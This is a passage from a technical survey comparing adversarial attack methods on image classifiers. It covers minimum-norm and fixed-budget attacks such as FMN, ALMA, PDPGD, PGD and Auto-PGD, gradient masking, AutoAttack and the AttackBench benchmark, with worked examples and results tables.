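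Rescaling to a sphere works poorly for other norms. In the linear example, the smallest L1 perturbation is (0, 0.5), which has an L1 size of 0.5. DDN's steps and rescaling would keep the two changes in the ratio 3 to 4 and produce (0.24, 0.32), which has an L1 size of 0.56.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which was developed from DDN but projects the perturbation onto a ball instead of rescaling it to a sphere. The projection leaves a perturbation already inside the ball unchanged. For L∞ the projection clips each change to ±ε, for L0 it keeps the ε largest changes, and for L1 it shrinks all changes by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their total is ε.

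FMN sets the budget ε by one of three rules:

- Until the first success, ε = ‖δ‖ + m/‖g‖_*, where m is the margin, g its gradient and ‖·‖_* the dual norm. This is the tangent's estimate of the distance to the boundary, added to the distance already covered.
- If the current image is correctly classified but an earlier one was not, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current image is misclassified, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

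In the linear example with L1 distance, the first budget is 2/4 = 0.5. A gradient step of length 1 leads to (0.6, 0.8), and the projection subtracts 0.45 from both entries to give (0.15, 0.35). The margin there is 0.15, so the attack has not yet succeeded and the budget rises to 0.5 + 0.15/4 = 0.5375. The next step and projection give about (0.07, 0.47), with a margin of −0.08. The perturbed input is therefore misclassified after two iterations, and the first entry of the perturbation is already close to zero. DDN would have needed many 5% changes to shrink its radius from 1 to this size.

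FMN also replaces the cross-entropy with the logit margin and decreases γ along a cosine curve so that the oscillations around the boundary die out. An attacker may start from an image of another class instead of the original. Ten steps of bisection then bring this starting point near the boundary before the search begins.

Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks under two kinds of tuning. In one, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. In the other, they used one setting for the whole dataset. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, the median distances after 1,000 forward passes were:

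| Norm | FMN, best for each image | Best rival, best for each image | FMN, one setting | Best rival, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9 | 8 | 33 | 152 |
| L1 | 2.95 | 3.08 | 4.18 | 49.83 |
| L2 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| L∞ | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.336 |

The attacks differ little when each has its best settings for each image. With one setting for all images, FMN does far better than its rivals for L0 and L1, so much of its advantage on this network is that it needs less tuning. On another MNIST network, trained with certified bounds, DDN did better than FMN even with the best settings for each image, with a median L2 distance of 0.79 compared with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on such networks.

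They also write that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps, but in their own measurements it needed more than 100 queries to come within 10% of its final distance in 13 of the 56 combinations of network, norm and attack type. In one of these it needed 631. For L∞, 34 queries were always enough.

### What tuning adds

FMN has no penalty weight, but it still has a step size, a loss and a schedule. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tested how much these choices matter for L∞ attacks. They allowed three losses (the logit margin, the cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio) and three optimisers (plain gradient descent, Adam and AdaMax, a variant of Adam). Gradient descent could use a cosine schedule or reduce its step size whenever progress stopped, which made 12 combinations in total.

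For each combination, the tuning procedure tries eight sets of numerical settings spread over the allowed range. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation from the settings, and uses the model to choose 24 more sets. This method, Bayesian optimisation, suits problems where each trial takes a lot of computation.

Mura and colleagues tuned the attack for each of 12 adversarially trained networks, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, then ran the best combination on 1,000 new images. At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, robust accuracy was 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points lower than with the original FMN. On one CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 63.5% to 59.6%.

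The difference-of-logits ratio was part of the best combination for all nine CIFAR-10 networks, and gradient descent with a cosine schedule was best for six of them. But the loss probably accounts for only a minor part of the improvement. Once its settings had been tuned, the original combination of logit margin, gradient descent and cosine schedule came second on three of the networks. It gained 1.9, 3.1 and 2.6 points on these, compared with 1.9, 3.4 and 3.9 for the best combination. Some of that gain may come from another change, since the new version steps along the sign of the gradient for L∞, whereas FMN rescales the gradient by its L2 length.

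The tuned version also omits FMN's estimate of the distance to the boundary, because the estimate would require a second gradient at each step when the attack uses another loss. Mura and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the estimate sped up the first steps but hardly changed the final result.

On three of the 12 networks, the best step size was at an end of the allowed range, so a wider range might have given a stronger attack. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on a batch of 128 images, so tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour. The attacker has to repeat the tuning for every new network but, unlike the search over c, not for every image.

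### A multiplier that changes at every step

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, keeps the distance penalty and replaces c times the loss with a function that has two adjustable numbers. With y for the value of the constraint, which is positive while the attack is failing, the function is

P(y) = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0

P(y) = μy / (1 − ρy) if y < 0

Its slope at the boundary is the multiplier μ. The slope rises above μ while the attack is failing and drops towards zero as the attack succeeds with more confidence. A larger ρ makes both changes sharper.

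A standard augmented Lagrangian method alternates between two loops. The inner loop minimises the distance plus P until it has nearly converged. The outer loop then replaces μ with the slope of P at the solution, and raises ρ if the constraint has not improved enough. Here is the result for the linear example, with squared L2 distance, the margin as the constraint, and μ and ρ both starting at 1:

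| Round | μ at the start | Distance at the minimum | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.606 | −1.03 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.436 | −0.179 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.407 | −0.035 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.401 | −0.007 |

In the first round, μ is too large and the perturbation goes well past the boundary. The slope of P there is 0.242, and this becomes the next μ. Over the following rounds, μ approaches 0.16, the Lagrange multiplier of this problem, and the distance approaches 0.4.

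Unlike the squared hinge, the penalty P has a nonzero slope at the boundary, so the search can stop exactly there once μ equals the Lagrange multiplier. The penalty parameter ρ therefore does not have to grow without limit, which would make the problem ill-conditioned.

Rony and colleagues found the standard method too slow for adversarial attacks, which usually run for a few hundred iterations in total. They also wanted a fixed number of iterations, which is impossible if the inner loop runs until it converges, and a good convergence test is hard to design. They therefore merged the inner and outer loops, so that each iteration updates μ and then takes one gradient step on the perturbation.

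Merging the loops makes μ unstable. Suppose the margin in the linear example is 2 at the first iteration and 1.5 at the second. Starting from μ = ρ = 1, the slope of P gives a new μ of 7 and then 29, although the search has barely begun. ALMA therefore moves μ only part of the way to its new value:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)P′(y)

With α = 0.9, μ rises to 1.6 and then to about 2.2. On one MNIST image, this smoothing shortened the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

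The rest of the algorithm has four main features:

- The constraint is a version of the difference-of-logits ratio, (z_y − largest other logit)/(z_(1) − z_(3)). For logits of 4, 3 and 1 with the first class as the true one, it equals 1/3.
- Every ten iterations, ρ grows by 20% if the attack has not yet succeeded and the constraint has fallen by less than 5%.
- The first step has whatever size increases the distance by a preset amount, typically a tenth of the expected final distance.
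- The step size stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with the other attacks on three datasets. The table gives median distances, averaged over several networks with a geometric mean. DDN, FMN and ALMA ran for 1,000 iterations. The first row shows the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 and EAD for L1. Each had nine runs, of up to 10,000 iterations for Carlini-Wagner and up to 1,000 for EAD.

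| Attack | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 | CIFAR-10, L1 | ImageNet, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over c | undefined | 0.40 | 0.57 | 5.44 | 12.83 |
| DDN | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 | – | – |
| FMN | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3.54 | 7.58 |
| ALMA | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 3.69 | 12.10 |

On ImageNet, ALMA's L2 perturbations were 39% shorter than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which used about 67 times as many gradients. The Carlini-Wagner median on MNIST is undefined because the attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of the four networks. ALMA succeeded on every image in all five columns.

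In L1, FMN found much shorter perturbations on ImageNet. Rony and colleagues note that its success rate was lower, about 94%. But their medians include failures, as the undefined value shows, so FMN's smaller median did not result from failing on difficult images. ALMA is also less suited to short runs. With 100 iterations, its median L2 distance on MNIST was 2.38, compared with 1.86 for DDN.

### Distances without a projection

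A penalty form is useful mainly because it works with almost any distance that has a gradient. DDN and FMN need a projection onto the set of perturbations within the budget, and FMN also needs a dual norm to estimate the distance to the boundary. Neither the projection nor the dual norm has a simple formula for the colour difference CIEDE2000 or the learned distance LPIPS.

ALMA handles them as it handles L2, since an augmented Lagrangian is a general method for constrained problems and only the distance term has to change. Rony and colleagues compared it with a Carlini-Wagner search that used the same distance and nine runs of up to 1,000 iterations:

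| Distance and dataset | Search over c | ALMA, 100 iterations | ALMA, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| CIEDE2000, ImageNet | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | 0.0047 | 0.0247 | 0.0060 |
| LPIPS, ImageNet | 0.0207 | 0.0159 | 0.0113 |

ALMA did better in three of the four cases. According to the paper's text, the search over c matched or beat ALMA for LPIPS on both datasets, but the paper's figures contradict this for ImageNet. The penalty form clearly worked better for LPIPS than a fixed-budget attack designed for that distance, which Rony and colleagues combined with a search over the budget and which reached only 0.054 and 0.058.

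They also tested PerC-AL, the attack from the previous section designed around colour difference. Its median on CIFAR-10 was 2.72, more than three times ALMA's. They found errors in PerC-AL's code that produced wrong colour differences and gradients. If the earlier comparison of PerC-AL with the Carlini-Wagner attack used the same code, its figures may be unreliable too.

### Perturbation and weight as opponents

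Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the penalty form as a game between two players. One player chooses the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + exp(m))

where m is the untargeted margin and the second term is its softplus. The other player chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which add up to 1. Their ratio λ₂/λ₁ is the penalty weight c.

The two players use different tests of success. The first needs a gradient, so it uses the softplus. The second only multiplies the weights by positive factors, so it can use the misclassification test itself. It raises c after a step that leaves the label correct and lowers c after a step that makes the label wrong. When c was fixed, the softplus gave the shortest successful perturbation at only one value of c. With these updates, c can move towards that value during the run, because any other value eventually leaves the search short of the boundary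 or too far beyond it.

(The formula that Matyasko and Chau print for the second player does not match this description. It multiplies λ₂ by an indicator that equals 1 after a success, so the weight would rise at the wrong time. Reversing the indicator fixes the direction, but the formula would then have no slope after a success and could never lower the weight. Their program presumably uses a signed value.)

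PDGD, the simpler version of the attack, takes gradient steps on both terms. PDPGD takes a gradient step on the softplus alone, then a proximal step that balances reducing the norm against staying close to the resulting point. For L1, this is the shrink-and-threshold step, with a threshold of t/c for step size t. For L2, it shortens the whole perturbation by t/c, and for L0, it sets changes below √(2t/c) to zero. On colour images, the L0 version sets all three colour changes of a pixel to zero unless the largest exceeds the threshold.

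The L∞ version addresses the oscillation that made ordinary gradient descent fail on this norm. The proximal step lowers the largest entries to a common level, with reductions that add up to t/c. For the earlier changes of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29, and a t/c of 0.1, all three entries become 0.26.

For convex problems, the proximal method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. The error of a subgradient method, the usual extension of gradient descent to functions with corners, shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T. A network's loss is not convex, so these rates are only a guide.

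Matyasko and Chau report that their attack outperformed the leading attacks for all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. A single run takes 500 iterations, but they also run it from 10 or 100 random starts and refine the best result for another 500. With 100 starts, the attack takes 50,500 gradient steps, nearly as many as the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on MNIST in Rony's tests, so it saves little computation. It uses those steps to try many starting points instead of many weights, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does.

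### Following the boundary, and charging for the excess

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) presents MarginAttack, which alternates between a restoration move and a projection move and uses neither a penalty weight nor a budget. The restoration move, like DeepFool, takes the shortest step to the boundary of the tangent approximation. The projection move then reduces the distance to the original input while keeping the margin roughly constant.

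Suppose the search on the linear example has reached the boundary at (0.667, 0), a distance of 0.667 from the original. DeepFool would stop there, but this search continues. The direction that reduces L2 distance fastest is (−1, 0), but following it would undo the attack. Removing the part of it that changes the margin leaves (−0.64, 0.48). A step of 0.2 times this vector leads to about (0.539, 0.096), which is still on the boundary but only 0.547 from the original. Repeating the move leads towards (0.24, 0.32), where no direction along the boundary reduces the distance.

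For L∞, a second version of the projection move worked better. It reduces the distance by a set proportion and lets the margin change. The next restoration move then corrects the margin.

MarginAttack provably converges to a local optimum once it is close enough, provided that the projection steps shrink over time and the boundary does not curve too sharply the wrong way. The proof allows the gradient to jump, as in networks of rectified linear units, but does not show that the optimum is the closest misclassified input overall. In the paper's experiments, MarginAttack found smaller distances than earlier minimum-distance attacks and ran significantly faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack.

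*CGDTest* (2023) uses a penalty for a fixed-budget search instead. Its constrained gradient descent, a different method from the attack of that name by Lin and colleagues, lets the search leave the budget but charges for the excess:

max(‖δ‖∞ − ε, 0) + η · (1 if the label is unchanged, otherwise 0)

If the budget ε is 0.02, a largest change of 0.03 adds 0.01 to the objective, and a largest change of 0.02 or less adds nothing. If η is 0.5, the total is zero exactly when the input is misclassified and within the budget. The second term is the original step function, so gradient descent requires a surrogate loss in its place.

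An objective that penalizes only distance beyond a fixed budget would accept any misclassified input within that budget, even with a surrogate loss, because it does not reward a smaller perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack uses a similar penalty, but it lowers the threshold above which the penalty applies as the search proceeds, which makes it a search for the minimum distance.

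## Direct gradient attacks and how the two approaches compare

A direct gradient attack does the fixed-budget search by stepping along the gradient of a loss and projecting the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget ε. It still requires a surrogate loss, usually the cross-entropy or the logit margin, but not the distance penalty or its weight c.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

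Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method. With L for the training loss on the correct label, the perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

The method moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. In a targeted attack, L is the loss for the target label and the attacker subtracts the step instead. On a linear classifier with two classes, the method gives the exact L∞ solution derived earlier. On a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images.

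The method needs one gradient, and Carlini and Wagner stress that its inventors designed it for speed and not to find the smallest perturbation. On a network, the slope at the original input can be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε. Take the margin from the earlier edge-switching example, now for an input that can change by any amount:

m(δ) = 1 − 5δ + 4.5δ²

The attack succeeds for any δ between about 0.26 and 0.85. But with a budget of 1, the fast gradient sign method steps directly to δ = 1 and fails because the margin there is 0.5.

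### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. The iterative gradient sign attack already does this, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version with random starts the standard test. Their projected gradient descent (PGD) runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
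2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Take a step of size α. For L∞ this means moving every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and for L2 it means moving a distance α along the gradient.
4. Project back into the budget and the box. For L∞ the projection clips each change to ±ε. For L2 it shortens the perturbation to length ε if it is too long.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

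Despite the "descent" in its name, untargeted PGD usually increases the loss, by descending on the loss's negative. In the example, starting from the original input with α = 0.2, PGD first reaches 0.2, where the margin is 0.18, and then 0.4, where the margin is −0.28 and the attack has succeeded. It continues to 0.6 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, because its fixed step of 0.2 skips over the minimum at 0.56.

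Random starts guard against a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to test how much the starting point matters. The final perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

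Their own accuracy figures suggest that small differences in loss can still decide whether an attack succeeds. On an MNIST network that they had trained to resist PGD, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was:

| Attack | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Restarts lowered the accuracy by more than two percentage points. Longer runs may help partly because they let pixels move farther. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel could move at most 0.4 in 40 steps, so one that started at the bottom of its range, 0.3 below its original value, could not reach the top.

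The same evaluation includes an attack labelled "CW", after Carlini and Wagner, which left 94.0% accuracy on MNIST after 40 steps. This attack is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss in place of the cross-entropy, and it has no distance penalty. The result is therefore a comparison of two losses within one method and is not evidence about the penalty form.

### Letting progress set the step size

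In PGD, the attacker must choose the step size α, and a bad choice can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, so more iterations help little. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress slows, which leaves the attacker only the number of iterations to choose.

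The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the whole region. After that, each update combines a projected gradient step with some momentum. With z for the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the new input is

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

where P is the projection. At certain checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
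- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best input it has found. The checkpoints come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size, which starts at 2ε, can't fall below ε/128.

On the one-dimensional example, with sign steps and the margin as the loss, Auto-PGD moves first to δ = 1, then to −0.25, and then to about 0.38, where the margin is −0.24. It reaches both sides of the original input within two steps, whereas PGD started from the original input never reaches the negative side.

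Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks that their designers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table gives the mean robust accuracy, with the PGD version that most often did best:

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Automatic step sizes lowered the average by one to two points, while replacing the cross-entropy with the margin lowered it by more than four. The choice of surrogate loss therefore mattered more than the step-size rule, even without a distance penalty to balance against the loss. The average does not show how unevenly the losses failed across networks. On individual networks, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the DLR, which removes the scale of the logits, and never more than 5 points better.

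### Choosing between a budget and a distance

A fixed-budget search such as PGD tests whether each image can be attacked within one budget, so measuring robust accuracy at several budgets takes a separate run for each. A minimum-distance search estimates the smallest adversarial perturbation for each image, and the evaluator can compute robust accuracy at every budget from those distances. For example, if the distances for four images are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.6 and 25% at a budget of 1.

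Fixed-budget and minimum-distance searches often perform similarly at a given budget, even though only the minimum-distance search tries to shorten the perturbation. On 25 CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Croce and Hein ran targeted Auto-PGD, a fixed-budget search, and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-distance search that repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the decision boundary. The robust accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on 20 of the 25 networks. FAB has no penalty weight, so this is evidence about minimum-distance searches in general rather than about the penalty form.

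The penalty form takes more computation because of the search over c. A hundred steps of PGD from 20 random starts use 2,000 gradients, while the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 54,007 on MNIST in Rony's tests. The gap narrows if the evaluator wants a minimum distance, because PGD must then search over ε. Testing ten values of ε at 2,000 gradients each takes 20,000 gradients. PGD also has settings to tune, but one good step size often suits a whole test set, whereas the best c varies from image to image. Auto-PGD sets the step size automatically.

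The two searches also end at different points. For the linear classifier with margin 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and an L2 budget of 0.6, PGD continues past the boundary to (0.36, 0.48), where the margin is −1. The penalty form with a hinge stops at (0.24, 0.32), where the margin is zero, unless the attacker uses κ to require more confidence. A slight variation in the network's output is likely to undo an attack that stops at the boundary, so Croce and Hein consider FAB unsuitable for testing defences that add randomness.

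PGD is the more practical choice for use during training because it runs for a fixed number of steps. Adversarial training has to attack each image again every time it comes up, because the network has changed since the last attack. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the L-BFGS penalty search was too slow for this and a single gradient sign step made it practical. Their training cut the error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, with large perturbation budgets, networks trained on single-step attacks had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps, and the trained network had 50.0% accuracy against the same seven-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps.

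A fixed budget also suits training because it defines in advance which perturbations the network should resist. A minimum-distance search would find a perturbation of a different size for each image, and the defender would have to decide which of them to train on.

### When gradients mislead the attacker

Both approaches fail when the gradient doesn't point towards an error. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network still misclassifies some nearby inputs, but its gradients don't help find them. Defensive distillation is an early example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and the other partially.

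They distinguish three causes and give a countermeasure for each:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that has no derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no gradient reaches the pixels. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but pretends when computing gradients that rounding changed nothing, which gives it a slope of 1.
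- *Stochastic gradients* vary from run to run because the defence transforms the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* come from very long computations, for instance a defence that repeatedly adjusts the input before classifying it. The attacker searches only among inputs that the defence would leave alone, and so no longer has to compute gradients through the adjustment.

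Like the surrogate loss, the first countermeasure replaces a function that has no useful slope with one that does. This approximation should be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward computation, the attack became much weaker or failed.

They also list five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
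- An attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The third sign is easy to check because an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which a classifier must always give the same label. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which means the attack must have failed.

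Other researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still appear robust because of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

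In Croce and Hein's evaluations, for example, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a 2019 CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang with a robust accuracy of 59.09%. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving 64.22%, so the second warning sign was absent. But other attacks showed that the true robust accuracy was at most 29.35%.

### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein respond to this problem with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that differ in their loss, their type of search or their use of gradients:

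- Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also run against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random, keeps changes that help, and never computes a gradient. It may query the network 5,000 times.

Each gradient attack runs for 100 iterations per start or target class. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. None of the four minimises a distance penalty plus a weighted loss, although FAB looks for the smallest perturbation.

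The table gives robust accuracy for five networks. The first three are defences by Pang and colleagues (2020), by Wang and Zhang, and by Xiao and colleagues (2020). Each layer in the defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only its k largest outputs. The last two are the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy each network's designers reported.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
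|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Pang's defence is a clear case of masking. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would conclude that the defence keeps 89% accuracy, close to its 93.5% on unperturbed images. The same algorithm, run with the targeted DLR loss for the same number of iterations per class, reduces the accuracy to zero. Square Attack's result was a warning of masking, because it uses no gradients and still did far better than the cross-entropy attack.

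On Xiao's defence, by contrast, Square Attack did best, and FAB found no adversarial example for any image that the network had classified correctly. FAB relies on a linear approximation of the boundary, but this network's outputs jump whenever a different set of units ranks among the k largest. So no single attack is safe to use alone. Targeted DLR came closest, with a robust accuracy always within 12 percentage points of the best single attack's. The gap reached 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

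A combination of attacks can also beat the strongest attack in it, because different attacks fool different images. On Wang and Zhang's defence, FAB alone reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%.

The MNIST row is relevant to the conjecture that PGD is about as strong as any attack using gradients. Square Attack did better than all three gradient attacks on that network, and it was the best or joint best on all nine MNIST networks in the study. Resisting PGD on MNIST therefore does not guarantee resistance to other attacks, though this does not refute the conjecture, because Square Attack uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, the conjecture held up well for the network of Mądry and colleagues, where all four attacks together lowered accuracy by less than two points more than their own 20-step PGD did.

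AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one. A defence can still fail against an attack designed specifically for it, as the countermeasures of Athalye and colleagues illustrate.

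### AttackBench: 102 implementations under one limit

AutoAttack ranks defences, but choosing an attack requires a fair comparison of attacks. The 2025 version of AttackBench provides one for gradient-based attacks on images. Cinà and colleagues object that researchers usually compare a new attack with earlier ones using different networks, measures and amounts of computation. They tested 102 implementations, many of them versions of the same attack from different software libraries.

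For CIFAR-10 they used five networks: one undefended, one with certified robustness, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and one with Xiao's defence. For ImageNet they used one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones, and ran only 35 of the implementations. All attacks were untargeted and used their default settings. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. An ordinary gradient step takes one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so this limit allows about 1,000 steps.

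To compare the two kinds of search, the benchmark converts PGD and similar attacks into minimum-distance attacks. It runs each attack at ten perturbation budgets, splitting the 2,000 passes among them, and chooses the budgets by doubling or halving at first and then bisecting. It also records the best perturbation found during the run, so an attack that returns only its last perturbation is not penalized.

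The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which has the shortest distance that any of the implementations found for each image. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. Let A be the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy from budget 0 to ε₀, and A* the same area for the best attack. The optimality score is

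(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the best scores 1, or 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final score averages over the networks. (The printed formula has the robust accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ. For the best attack that is zero, and the score would then be A/A*, which rises as an attack gets worse. The accompanying text makes clear that ρ should be the accuracy on unperturbed images.)

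Suppose a network classifies three images correctly and the best distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. An attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.6 for the first two images and fails on the third, which counts as a distance of 1. Then ε₀ is 1, and the average of 1 minus the distance is 0.433 for the best attack and 0.4 for this one, so its score is 0.4/0.433, or 92%.

On CIFAR-10 the leading attacks were:

| Distance | Highest score | Next | Attack with a search over c |
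|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | – |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD for L1, 90.9 | EAD, about 70 |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2 | Carlini-Wagner, about 82 |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | Carlini-Wagner, 62.5 |

The Carlini-Wagner score for L2 is its best implementation's average over the five networks. In L∞, Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5, slightly below the 62.9 of the fast gradient sign method, which used 20 gradients in all.

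The better approach depends on the norm. Objectives with a distance penalty lead in L1, where PDPGD minimises a penalty form whose weight changes at every step, and in L0, where σ-zero adds its surrogate loss to a smoothed count of changed values. Direct gradient attacks lead in L∞, where clipping replaces an awkward penalty. In L2, DDN, with its changing radius, ties with Auto-PGD. The attacks that did badly were those that restart for every new value of c, which suggests that the weakness is the restarts rather than the penalty.

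The ranking on ImageNet is similar, but the scores are closer together. σ-zero scored highest in L0, with 99.8, and targeted Auto-PGD scored highest in L∞, with 99.2. In L1, Auto-PGD scored 98 and PDPGD 97.3, but Auto-PGD took three times as long. EAD rose to 90.7, so its weak result on CIFAR-10 does not hold generally.

Most of the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Few of the leading attacks use Adam, the optimizer Carlini and Wagner relied on.

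### How far to trust the scores

AttackBench's limit on passes severely restricts the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its usual nine runs of 10,000 steps need 180,000 passes, 90 times the limit, so Cinà and colleagues shortened both the runs and the search over c. The scores are a fair guide to how the attack performs within 1,000 steps, but not to how short a perturbation it can find without a limit. Even with the shorter search, three implementations scored between 95.5 and 96 in L2 on the undefended network, where the highest score was 98.9. The attack lost most of its points on the other networks, especially the certified one, where no implementation scored above 60.3.

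Averaging also obscures how masking affects each attack. DDN beat Auto-PGD in L2 on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, and their averages tie only because Auto-PGD scored 92.8 on Xiao's defence and DDN 83.2. ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack, had the highest score on one adversarially trained network and tied for the highest on the undefended one, but dropped to 37.6 on Xiao's defence. FAB in L∞ fell from 97.7 on the undefended network to below 5 on Xiao's. An evaluator with no reason to suspect masking might sensibly prefer ALMA to attacks with a higher average.

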